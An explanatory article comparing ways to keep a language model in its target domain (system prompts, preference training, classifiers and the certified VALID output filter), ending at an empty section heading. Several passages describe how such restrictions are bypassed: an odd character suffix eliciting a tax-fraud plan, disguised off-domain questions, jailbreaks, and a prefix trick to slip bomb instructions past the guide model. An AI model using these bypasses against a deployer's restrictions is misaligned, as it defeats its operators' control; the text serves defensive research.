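# Keeping a Language Model in Its Target Domain: Preference Training Compared with Test-Time Filtering

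## What staying in a domain means and where it can be enforced

Developers train language models on a large part of the public web, so the models can discuss almost anything. Many organisations want a model for only one purpose, such as answering questions about a bank's accounts or about health at a hospital. Restricting a general model in this way is called scoping or domain restriction, among other names. The simplest method is to write the restriction into the model's instructions. Engineers can also train the model to decline everything else, or add a filter that discards unwanted outputs before the user reads them.

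*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a public health service that offers citizens a chatbot for simple health questions. A user asks the chatbot for help with tax fraud, and it declines. When the user sends the same request with a string of odd characters at the end, the chatbot replies with a five-point plan.

The deployer has several reasons to object to off-topic use. Each answer uses computation, so people who treat the health chatbot as a free general assistant increase the deployer's bill. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), which describes a support system for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive, gives wasted computation as one reason for turning off-topic messages away early. The deployer's reputation is also at risk. Emde and colleagues cite a supermarket's meal planner that made the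 news because it returned toxic recipes, including one for chlorine gas, when users entered toxic ingredients, although restricting it to cooking might not have prevented this, since these were still recipes. The law may also require a deployer to verify its system, which is hard for health questions and nearly impossible for a system that may answer anything. In regulated software, even a correct answer can be a breach if it is outside the system's domain. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a diagnosis from an assistant meant for questions about configuring a clinical research platform.

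### Wanted, forbidden and harmless outputs

Emde and colleagues start from all the text a model could produce. The target domain is the part the deployer wants, such as answers to health questions, and everything else is out-of-domain. Some out-of-domain text, such as gibberish, is harmless, so they define a smaller forbidden set within it that contains only the outputs worth guarding against.

To decide whether to forbid an out-of-domain output, a deployer can ask whether an adversary would want it and whether it could harm users, the deployer or anyone else. A recipe for tax fraud meets both criteria, so the deployer should forbid it, while "The sky is blue" repeated three times meets neither and can stay in the remainder. A love poem is harder to classify. It hurts nobody, but users often ask for poems, and the deployer may reasonably forbid them if enough requests would add significantly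 to the health service's costs. The boundary therefore seems to depend partly on the deployer's budget, which may be why Emde and colleagues offer the two questions only as guidance.

The domain is defined by outputs, not requests, so a tax question does no harm if the model declines it. A drawback of this definition is that a short output may not reveal its topic. For example, "10 million people every year" could answer a question about geography or about a disease. Emde and colleagues removed such responses from their medical test data and, when applying their method, concentrated on responses of at least ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

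Confining a model to a domain is also different from teaching it about the domain. Developers fine-tune a model on medical text, which means continuing its training on a narrower collection, because they want better medical answers. That text doesn't teach the model to decline a tax question, and it may not improve the medical answers either. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with its general-purpose counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. The medical version did worse on both and was more overconfident about medical terms. This comparison covers only one model family and one field, but it is reason enough not to assume that a "medical model" is better at medicine, let alone restricted to it.

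### Response probabilities, SFT and preference pairs

A model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the tokens so far, and draws one. The probability of a whole response y to a request x is the product of those steps:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild fever. The model gives the four words of "Rest and drink water" probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and gives stopping there a probability of 0.9. The response has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when each step is fairly likely. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each have a combined probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum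 (here 100 × ln 0.5, or about −69.3).

Training changes these probabilities. A filter leaves them alone and throws away some of the responses that the model draws.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of training for this purpose. It takes requests paired with desired responses and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities, to make each desired response more likely. The trainer does this by minimising −ln P(y | x). If training raises the probability of the fever answer from 0.072 to 0.2, this value falls from 2.63 to 1.61. To confine a model with SFT, the trainer mixes health questions and their answers with off-domain questions and a fixed refusal. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) used the refusal "I cannot answer that" when they compared scoping methods in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*.

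A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response that the model should learn to avoid. For the tax request, the trainer marks the refusal as preferred and the working answer as dispreferred. For the fever question, the labels are reversed. SFT on the refusal never shows the model the tax answer, whereas training on the pair rewards the model for favoring the refusal over that answer.

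The abbreviation OOD causes confusion because papers use it for both out-of-domain, meaning outside what the deployer wants, and out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Emde and colleagues use it in the first sense, and Yunis and colleagues use it in the second. Suppose a health chatbot's training data includes tax questions and poetry requests as examples of what to refuse. A new tax question is out-of-domain but similar to the training data. A request for a sandwich recipe is out-of-domain and, if the training data contained nothing like it, also out-of-distribution. A health question in a dialect missing from the training data is in-domain but out-of-distribution, and the model may wrongly refuse it. Trainers cannot list every off-domain topic, so keeping the model in its domain depends heavily on whether it also refuses kinds of off-domain requests that were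 not in its training data.

### The prompt, the weights and the output

A system prompt is text that the deployer places before every conversation, describing the model's role and limits. It is easy to write and quick to change. But the model processes it together with the user's message as one sequence of text, and a well-chosen message can override it.

Training puts the restriction into the model's weights, so it adds no extra step to each answer. The same weights also produce the in-domain answers, so careless training can damage them. Training also does not reliably stop a determined user. Emde and colleagues point to a large body of work on jailbreaks, requests written to get around a model's training, which recover material that the training had suppressed.

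An output filter works outside the model and discards out-of-domain responses. VALID, the filter that Emde and colleagues propose, comes with a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the probability of a given output, whatever the prompt. A deployer can also filter requests. At the protein archive's help desk, a brief call to a language model classifies each message as on-topic or off-topic before the system looks anything up. A system prompt covers messages that pass this check but cannot be answered from the archive's documents. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a request filter that can be built from in-domain data alone. This is useful because a health service, for example, has plenty of health questions but no complete collection of questions on other topics.

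### Measuring whether a model keeps to its domain

A model that declines every request has a perfect record on tax questions and is useless. Any fair comparison therefore needs more than one number. Yunis and colleagues report four:

- Refusals on in-domain requests, ideally 0%.
- Refusals on off-domain requests of kinds seen in training, ideally 100%.
- Refusals on off-domain requests of unseen kinds, also ideally 100%. This shows whether the model has learned a general restriction or a list of banned topics.
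- Answer quality on in-domain requests. Yunis and colleagues use accuracy for their two classification tasks and, for the rest, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer. They call this a rough proxy.

The counterpart of the first measure for a filter is the false rejection rate, the share of in-domain outputs that it wrongly discards. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* warns that wrongful rejections may fall unevenly across topics or groups of users. An average rate can hide these differences.

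### What a system prompt achieves by itself

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of the system prompt alone. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt gave the assistant's role, what it should and should not do, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply for off-domain requests, and worked examples of answers and refusals. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 in-domain questions for each assistant, and three annotators checked them. The off-domain requests were 3,351 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from virology to international law. Every model was tested on these questions in plain form and in a disguised form, which another model had reworded to look like in-domain requests while keeping the question itself.

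The table gives the English results, in per cent, for eleven of the models. Higher is better in every column, and the number in brackets is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | In-domain questions answered | Plain off-domain questions refused | Disguised off-domain questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
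| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

A good system prompt on a strong model is nearly enough to keep it from answering plain out-of-domain questions, but most strong models do worse when those questions are disguised. GPT-5 answers more than a third of the disguised questions, and Qwen-3 (235B), which refuses almost all the plain ones, answers over 70%. Only Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do well in all three columns. Mistral (24B) and GPT-4o mini do reasonably well on disguised questions, but they also refuse about 27% and 35% of in-domain questions, respectively. Unlike most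 of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku does far worse on plain questions than on disguised ones.

Lei and colleagues combine the three columns into one score, the harmonic mean of the in-domain share and the average of the two refusal shares. For Llama-3.3 (70B), the average refusal share is (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97, and the score is 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93. A harmonic mean is low when either value is low, so a model that answered everything and refused nothing would score zero. The score does not measure the quality of the in-domain answers.

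The benchmark has limitations. Exam questions are a narrow sample of what people type into a bank's chatbot. To screen out on-topic questions, Lei and colleagues had a small model check each question against one randomly chosen assistant. All 21 assistants share the final set, so some "off-domain" questions may be within some assistant's domain. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores vary so widely between them that they are a poor guide to any flagship model of late 2026, though many deployers run small or older models to save money. Lei and colleagues also say they believe that answering a forbidden but harmless question shows a loss of control that is a bad sign for serious cases, but the benchmark does not test this.

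The wording of the system prompt greatly affects how often a model refuses off-domain questions. Lei and colleagues cut their system prompts into eight paragraphs and added them back one at a time. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 18.4% of plain off-domain questions with only the first paragraph, 84.6% with six, and 70.7% with all eight. It never refused more than 5% of disguised questions. They conclude that prompt length has little influence on in-domain answers, which holds for Llama but not for Mistral (24B). As the prompt grew, Mistral's refusals of disguised questions rose from 6.8% to 76.6%, but the share of in-domain questions it answered fell from 90.6% to 71.7%. At least some of its apparent improvement at spotting disguised questions looks like a general readiness to refuse.

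Some models did much better with a reminder after the user's message telling them to go back to their system prompt. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still answered 98.3% of in-domain ones. But the same reminder cut the share of in-domain questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 96.7% to 56.6%, so a deployer would have to test it on the particular model.

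Answering one disguised off-domain question can also make a model less likely to refuse others later in the conversation. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 (70B) at first refused 99.6% of plain off-domain questions, but it refused 53.0% after answering a single disguised one. Mistral (24B) still refused more than 99% of plain questions after answering a disguised one, but its refusal rate for disguised questions dropped from 92.9% to 29.2%.

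Evidence from 2026 is more limited. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested a drug discovery agent with ten out-of-scope questions, such as a request to design a metal-organic framework, a porous crystalline material. The language model that graded the replies rated them clear and relevant, but the agent seldom recognised that the kind of molecule was outside its scope. Ten questions are too few to establish much, but they test how the agent handles undisguised requests that fall just outside its scope and resemble its ordinary work. Exam questions about law or virology mostly leave out such requests.

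## Rejecting and filtering outputs at test time

A deployer who does not trust the system prompt alone can add a filter for requests or responses. Most such filters are classifiers, small models that label text as on-topic or off-topic with measurable error rates. VALID instead compares the probabilities that two language models assign to the same response, which makes its certificate possible.

### Classifying requests and responses

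Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built input classifiers for deployers who have no user data yet. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user message, with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages. They then trained two small classifiers on part of this data to decide whether a message fits its system prompt. Because the system prompt is part of the input, the same classifier can serve a health assistant and a legal one.

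On 17,201 held-out pairs, the better classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages (its recall), and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic (its precision). The other classifier had a recall of 95% and the same precision. A simpler method caught only 42% of the off-topic messages. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags a message if its embedding is not similar enough to the system prompt's.

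The precision figures depend on the even split between on-topic and off-topic messages. They imply that the classifier with 95% recall wrongly flags about 1% of on-topic messages. If only 50 of every 1,000 messages to a health chatbot were off-topic, the classifier would catch about 47 of them and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 950, so roughly one in six flagged messages would be a legitimate health question.

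Both classifiers did worse on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and benign requests. One classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.99 to 0.72, and the other's fell from 0.97 to 0.83. Chua and colleagues paired each request with a randomly chosen system prompt, so many of the benign requests were probably off-topic too, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

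*Fence* (2026) tests a newer classifier on real user queries. The classifier is Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, further trained on synthetic examples derived from 250 real queries. The human-labelled test set has 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic queries. The classifier labelled 76% of them correctly, but a filter that let everything through would have scored 77%. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, is a fairer measure. The classifier scored 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.44 for Gemma-3-1B without this training. Letting everything through would also score 0.44.

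Together, the accuracy and macro F1 imply that the trained classifier caught about half of the off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 15% of the on-topic ones. The test set is small and the topic differs from those in the 2024 work, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the gap between 99% on synthetic messages and about half on real ones is a good reason to distrust results on synthetic data. *BARRED* (2026) reports more encouraging results for synthetic training data. Several language models debate the label of each borderline example before a small classifier learns from it. On four tasks with custom policies, classifiers with three billion weights matched or beat much larger general models.

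An output classifier runs after the model has written its response. This takes more compute, but the response often reveals a topic that was disguised in the request. Lei and colleagues found that about 99% of their disguised exam questions had the same correct answer as the originals, so a full answer to a disguised virology question is still about virology.

A deployer can also check both the user's query and the model's answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that looks up passages in railway documents before it answers. It rejects the query if the average similarity between the embeddings of the query and the passages is below 0.3. After the model has written an answer, the system also compares the answer with the passages and rejects it if the similarity is below 0.5. The second check can also catch some invented answers,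 because text that doesn't come from the documents tends to be less similar to them.

### How VALID chooses which responses to return

VALID uses two language models. The first, L, is a capable general model that writes the responses. The other, G, is a guide model, which learns only from text in the target domain and writes nothing that the user sees. Emde and colleagues adapted the procedure from a method by Vyas, Kakade and Barak for preventing copyright violations. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

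1. L draws a response y, which has N tokens.
2. The filter computes log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)], where L(y | x) is the probability that L gives the response after this prompt, and G(y) is the probability that the guide model gives it without seeing any prompt.
3. If the result is at most k × N, the user receives y. The deployer chooses the threshold k.
4. Otherwise the filter discards y and L draws again, up to T draws in total.
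5. If the filter rejects all T responses, the system abstains.

L can give a fairly high probability to fluent text on almost any subject. The guide model gives a high probability only to text that resembles its training data. When both probabilities are fairly high, the ratio is small and the response is probably in-domain. When L finds the response likely and the guide model finds it very unlikely, the ratio is large. (Direct Preference Optimization also uses a log ratio of two models' probabilities, as its implicit reward.)

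The threshold has to grow with the length of the response. Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to each token of an in-domain response and 0.01 to each token of an out-of-domain one. The log ratio, log₂(L/G), then grows by log₂ 2 = 1 per token in-domain and by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 per token out-of-domain. A fixed threshold of 20 would reject a 25-token in-domain answer about health, whose log ratio is 25, and accept a five-token out-of-domain answer about tax, whose log ratio is about 17. Dividing the log ratio by the length gives 1 for the health answer and 3.3 for the tax answer, so any per-token threshold k between those values separates the two.

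A small in-domain model that answered users in place of L would have little ability to discuss tax fraud, but it would also be worse at its intended task. Emde and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which models had to sort or otherwise rearrange strings of characters. L produced valid sequences 91% to 93% of the time, while a small model trained only on the target task did so 60% to 67% of the time. VALID needs the guide model only to recognise the domain, which is easier than answering questions about it.

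### The certificate and its proof

Let M be the whole system, including the filter. The theorem behind VALID states that, for every prompt x and every response y of N tokens,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof has two cases for any prompt x and response y. If L(y | x) is greater than 2^(kN) × G(y), the filter rejects y whenever L draws it, so M never returns y and the bound holds. Otherwise, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and the filter accepts y. M returns y on a particular draw only if the system reaches that draw and L then produces y, so the chance of this is at most L(y | x), and therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Summing over the T draws gives the bound.

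The right-hand side does not contain x. No string a user sends can change G(y), because the guide model never receives it. The string also cannot change k, T or the length of a given response.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to output "The cow drinks milk", an example from Emde and colleagues. Telling the model to repeat the sentence makes L(y | x) very high, but this also raises the ratio, so the filter rejects the sentence. To get it past the filter, the attacker must find a prompt that makes L less likely to write it, and even the best such prompt can't raise the probability above the bound.

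*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee for a language model that screens out malicious requests. Unlike ordinary test results, the guarantee covers prompts that nobody has tried yet, but only if they come from the same distribution as the labelled examples used for calibration. A change in the users or in the mix of attacks can invalidate it, and it does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter.

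Emde and colleagues call the bound for a single response an atomic certificate. A domain certificate at level ε requires this bound to be at most ε for every forbidden response. Nobody can list every forbidden response, so in practice they take the largest bound in a test set of out-of-domain responses. The certificate covers every prompt, but its coverage of forbidden responses is estimated from a sample.

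### A ten-token example

Suppose two responses have ten tokens each and the same token probabilities as before, with k = 2 and T = 1. L gives each response a probability of 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ after the user's prompt. The factor 2^(kN) is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million.

| | In-domain response | Out-of-domain response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guide model's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Guide model's probability of the response, G(y) | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ |
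| Log ratio (threshold 20) | 10 | 33.2 |
| Filter's decision | accept | reject |
| Upper bound for any prompt | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| L's own probability after this prompt | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The bound for the in-domain response is about a thousand times L's probability, so it does not restrict L here. The bound for the out-of-domain response is about one ten-thousandth of L's probability, so the filter always rejects that response after this prompt. No other prompt can make the system return it with a probability above about 10⁻¹⁴.

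The bound can also be written as T × (2ᵏ × g)^N, where g is the guide model's geometric mean probability per token. With k = 2, each token contributes a factor of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 in-domain and 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 out-of-domain. The bound shrinks as the response gets longer if this factor is below 1, but if the factor is above 1, the bound grows and becomes uninformative once it exceeds 1, which soon happens. A smaller k tightens every bound but also makes the filter reject more in-domain responses.

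### Tests on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains. They trained every guide model from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

| Target domain | L | Size of guide model | Out-of-domain test text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 33.7 million weights | Film reviews, sentence pairs from a language test, an old Bible |
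| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 109.3 million weights | Newsgroup posts on other subjects and the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million weights | Non-medical questions and answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset |

Emde and colleagues first trained the medical guide model on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical research questions. They then trained it on L's answers to PubMedQA questions so that it would recognise L's style.

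When k was set to give a 10% false rejection rate, at least 95% of the out-of-domain responses in each of the three domains had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. This result is less impressive than it looks because the responses in the Shakespeare and news tests were 128 tokens long, and responses of that length have tiny probabilities even without a filter.

A better measure is how many times smaller the certificate is than L's own probability for the same response, which Emde and colleagues call the constriction ratio. For the medical test, at the same 10% false rejection rate, the median ratio was about 10²⁴, and 99% of the ratios were above 10⁶. These ratios probably understate what the certificate adds, because they use L's probability given the ordinary question, and an attacker's prompt could make that probability much higher.

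The filter also separated medical from non-medical answers well. At k = 5.35, which allows L's typical probability per token to be about 41 times the guide model's, it rejected 99% of the SQuAD answers and only 1% of the medical ones. The median constriction ratio was still 10¹⁹.

Those answers came from the datasets, whereas in use the filter would screen answers written by L. When Emde and colleagues repeated the medical test with L's own answers, a 1% false rejection rate gave a median constriction ratio of 10⁻¹⁰, meaning that the typical certificate was ten billion times looser than L's ordinary probability. The median rose to 10¹⁸ at a 5% false rejection rate and to 10³³ at 10%, although at least a tenth of the certificates still did not restrict L under the ordinary prompt. To get certificates that restrict most out-of-domain answers, a deployer therefore has to accept noticeably more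 than 1% false rejections.

A deployer is more likely to start with the required level of safety and ask how many false rejections it would cause. For a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ on the medical test set, the false rejection rate was 15% with a single draw. Allowing five draws roughly halved the false rejection rate over most values of k, but loosened the bound only by a factor of five. If every health question had the same independent 15% chance of rejection on each draw, five draws would leave almost no false rejections. The much smaller improvement suggests that the filter keeps rejecting answers to the same questions. Redrawing also helps only if L's answers vary, so it does nothing if L always picks the most likely token.

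Larger guide models generally gave better results, but not always. On L's own medical answers, at a 10% false rejection rate, the median constriction ratio was 10²⁴ for the guide model with 27 million weights, 10³⁵ for the one with 60 million and 10³³ for the one with 184 million. Emde and colleagues suspect that the largest guide model had begun to overfit its limited training data, although that model did best on the domain certificate.

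### What the certificate costs in correct answers

Emde and colleagues also measured how the certificate affects performance on PubMedQA, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Each question has a short answer (yes, no or maybe) and a longer reference answer. They counted a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer.

Without the filter, L scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. The filter thus reduced the number of correct answers by about one eleventh at the looser level and about one third at the tighter one. VALID examined the reference answers, so these scores do not measure how often it would accept explanations written by L.

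The results were much worse on the medical and biological exam questions in MMLU. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1, the loosest certificate, which rules nothing out, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues found that the guide model gave some of these exam answers probabilities as low as those of non-medical text. It had been trained on biomedical research questions, which are phrased differently from exam questions on anatomy or nutrition. The answers were in-domain but out-of-distribution, so the filter rejected many of them. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide model on exam-style questions would help considerably. A health service would need training text that resembles what its chatbot writes for patients, and research abstracts alone would probably not be enough.

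Topics close to the target domain are also difficult. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* tested a similar likelihood ratio, between a general model and a version of it fine-tuned on in-domain text, but without a certificate and on input texts rather than responses. With the threshold set to catch 95% of out-of-domain texts, the ratio wrongly flagged less than 2% of in-domain texts when the out-of-domain texts came from quite different datasets, such as film reviews. It wrongly flagged 67% to 80% when the task was to tell one category of news from the other three in the same collection. A score based on the model's internal states did better on the news task, but its error rates were still mostly between 30% and 60%.

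Part of this difficulty arises because the categories overlap. A report on Intel's profits appears under science and technology in that collection but would fit just as well under business. The request filter in *SCOPE* (2026), which adds up evidence over a stream of requests, also detected distant topics faster than neighbouring ones. VALID's medical test used general-knowledge questions as its out-of-domain data, so it gives little indication of how the filter would treat questions about nearer topics such as health insurance or veterinary medicine.

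### A limit on each response is not a limit on their total

Emde and colleagues give an example of how a deployer might choose ε. If a system answers ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and the deployer can tolerate one response a year from a set of out-of-domain responses, they recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹.

This is enough for any single forbidden response, which the system would return less than once a year on average. But the certificate limits each response separately, so it is not enough for the whole set. A plan for tax fraud can be worded in a great many ways. If a million of them each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the system would return one of them with probability 10⁻³ per request, which is once every 100 seconds on average at ten requests per second. The true rate could be far lower, since 10⁻⁹ is an upper limit and most of the individual limits would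 be tighter, but the certificate does not rule out a rate this high.

Emde and colleagues note that adding up the atomic certificates would give a limit on the total. They consider this impractical, because the forbidden set is too large to list and too hard to define. The formula shows how demanding such a limit would be. For forbidden responses of N tokens, the sum is

2^(kN) × T × (the probability that the guide model would itself write a forbidden response of N tokens)

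With k = 2, N = 10 and T = 1, this limit is below 1 only if the guide model writes forbidden text less than about once in a million attempts. With 100 tokens, it would have to do so less than about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. A guide model trained only on medical text might write tax advice extremely rarely, but no feasible number of samples could show that it does so rarely enough.

For off-topic answers in general, the deployer therefore has to rely on the filter's measured rejection rate, such as the 99% for SQuAD answers. The theorem does not guarantee that rate against an attacker, who can keep trying requests until the filter accepts an answer.

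### Short answers, false answers and copied text

Because the guide model does not receive the prompt, short answers that do not reveal their topic can get past VALID. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a user asks a tax chatbot "How often should I shower?" The filter may accept "Once a year", which would be a reasonable answer about tax reports. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the word "shower" would appear and the guide model could give the answer a low probability.

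VALID also does not check whether an in-domain answer is correct. A small guide model has little knowledge of the world and may assign similar probabilities to "take this with food" and "do not take this with food". Emde and colleagues say the method can probably "shush" a model but not align it. A health service would need another safeguard against bad medical advice.

Finally, an attacker might influence the guide model through the response. The attacker could prompt L to begin its answer with a particular string and then explain how to build a bomb. If that string made the guide model assign a high probability to whatever followed, the filter might accept the answer. The theorem would still hold, but the bound for that response would be loose. Emde and colleagues consider the attack difficult because the attacker sees only whether the filter accepted a response, not the guide model's probabilities.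 The guide model was also never trained on text about bombs. However, the domain certificates in their experiments come from ordinary dataset answers, which contain no such strings, so they do not measure how well VALID would withstand this attack.

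## Building preference pairs for a domain

In the basic template for preference training, the trainer favours the answer on in-domain prompts and the refusal on off-domain prompts.

Yunis and colleagues used this template for DPO, with answers from existing datasets and their fixed refusal. By default, they trained on 2,048 prompts of each kind.

The first two rows of the table apply the template to the health chatbot. The last row pairs an in-domain response with an out-of-domain one for the same prompt.

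| Kind of pair | Prompt | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer over refusal | How do I treat a mild fever? | Rest and drink water. | I can only help with health questions. |
| Refusal over answer | How do I fill in my tax return? | I can only help with health questions. | Start by adding up your income for the year. |
| In-domain over out-of-domain | I get headaches at work. What could help? | Drink enough water and rest your eyes regularly. | Ask your manager for shorter hours and check your contract. |

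### Why the data needs both halves

If the data contains only off-domain pairs, a model can satisfy all of them by refusing everything. Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests on every topic, so its odds of refusing are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. If training multiplies these odds by 500 on every prompt, the model refuses about 91% of both tax questions and health questions. Once the trainer adds in-domain pairs, the same change makes the model worse on half of the data, so it has to learn to distinguish in-domain prompts from off-domain ones.

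A model trained only on in-domain pairs learns to answer, which most models already do too readily. The starting model determines how much it needs each kind of pair. In the system-prompt tests by Lei and colleagues, Llama-3.1 (8B) answered nearly everything, so it mainly needs off-domain pairs. Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94.2% of plain off-domain questions but answered only 73.7% of in-domain ones, so it needs in-domain pairs at least as much as off-domain ones.

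The two halves also prevent the model from learning that shorter responses are better. A refusal may have ten tokens and a tax answer two hundred. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes DPO data for a general-purpose model, deals with length bias by dropping every pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That rule would delete nearly all pairs of a refusal and an answer. With equal numbers of in-domain and off-domain pairs, the shorter response is preferred about half the time, so length alone doesn't predict the label.

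The model can also learn shortcuts from the prompts. If every health prompt is a question and every off-domain prompt is a command, the model may learn to refuse commands. Lei and colleagues had their in-domain questions written in several styles, including definitions, scenarios and negative questions. A trainer could use the same styles for both in-domain and off-domain prompts. The off-domain prompts should also cover many subjects, since their variety strongly affects whether the model refuses unfamiliar requests.

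### Pairs that contrast two topics

In the headache example, both responses answer the user, and training on the pair teaches the model which subject to write about. Such pairs are useful when a request could be answered within either subject or when long answers tend to wander off topic. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) includes them in its data for a language tutor, where the dispreferred response to a learner's valid question may be wrong, misleading or outside the tutor's intended scope.

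Such pairs don't teach the model when to refuse. To use them on a tax question, the trainer would have to mark some health text as preferred over the tax answer. A model trained this way might respond to a question about tax returns with advice on managing stress, which would be in-domain but would confuse the user more than a refusal. These pairs therefore seem better as an addition to the basic template than as a replacement for it.

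### Dialogues with off-topic interruptions

Users often go off topic in the middle of a conversation. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, built 1,080 synthetic dialogues to train models for this. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, used them for SFT, so the data contains refusals but no dispreferred responses. They built it as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, including health, banking and taxes. One health scenario was scheduling an eye exam.
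2. It then wrote a detailed system prompt for each scenario, covering what to discuss, what to avoid, the tone and the course of the conversation.
3. A language model wrote two on-topic dialogues per scenario, with about ten user turns each.
4. For each dialogue, the model wrote five distractors, which are user messages meant to draw the chatbot off topic, and chose where to insert them.
5. The team followed each distractor with the same reply: "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario."

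The team made one version of the data with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model. Mixtral often wrote on-topic messages when asked for distractors, so they filtered its output with a model trained on the GPT-4 version.

They then fine-tuned an NVIDIA model with 43 billion weights and tested it on banking dialogues, which they had left out of the training data. Because the synthetic distractors, written by GPT-4 Turbo, seemed too easy, they also asked two experts to write five distractors for each of 20 banking dialogues. The table gives the results in per cent, with those for the human-written distractors in the last column.

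| Model | Synthetic distractors refused | Human-written distractors refused | On-topic turns answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA 43B before this training | 22.9 | 10.1 | 99.1 |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4 version | 99.2 | 74.7 | 99.5 |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral version | 99.8 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, not fine-tuned | 74.0 | 52.5 | 99.7 |

Training on the GPT-4 version raised recall on synthetic distractors from 0.229 to 0.992 in a field that the training data did not cover. The trained model still answered about a quarter of the human-written distractors. Training on the Mixtral version improved a smaller model, Llama-3 (8B), from 16.1% to 81.0% on human-written distractors.

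The measured improvement may be somewhat too large because Sreedhar and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases the trained models had learned to use, such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". An untrained model that politely changed the subject could be counted as having answered, although its instructions did ask for a standard reply.

Before training, the 43B model was more likely to engage with distractors late in a conversation. In a test on 20 dialogues, it engaged with 22% of them at the first turn and 86% at the ninth. After training, it engaged with at most 2% at any position. Preference pairs should therefore include off-domain requests at different depths in the conversation. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a simple way to do this for general preference data, in which each assistant turn becomes a separate training input with everything before it as the prompt.

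### Requests just outside the domain

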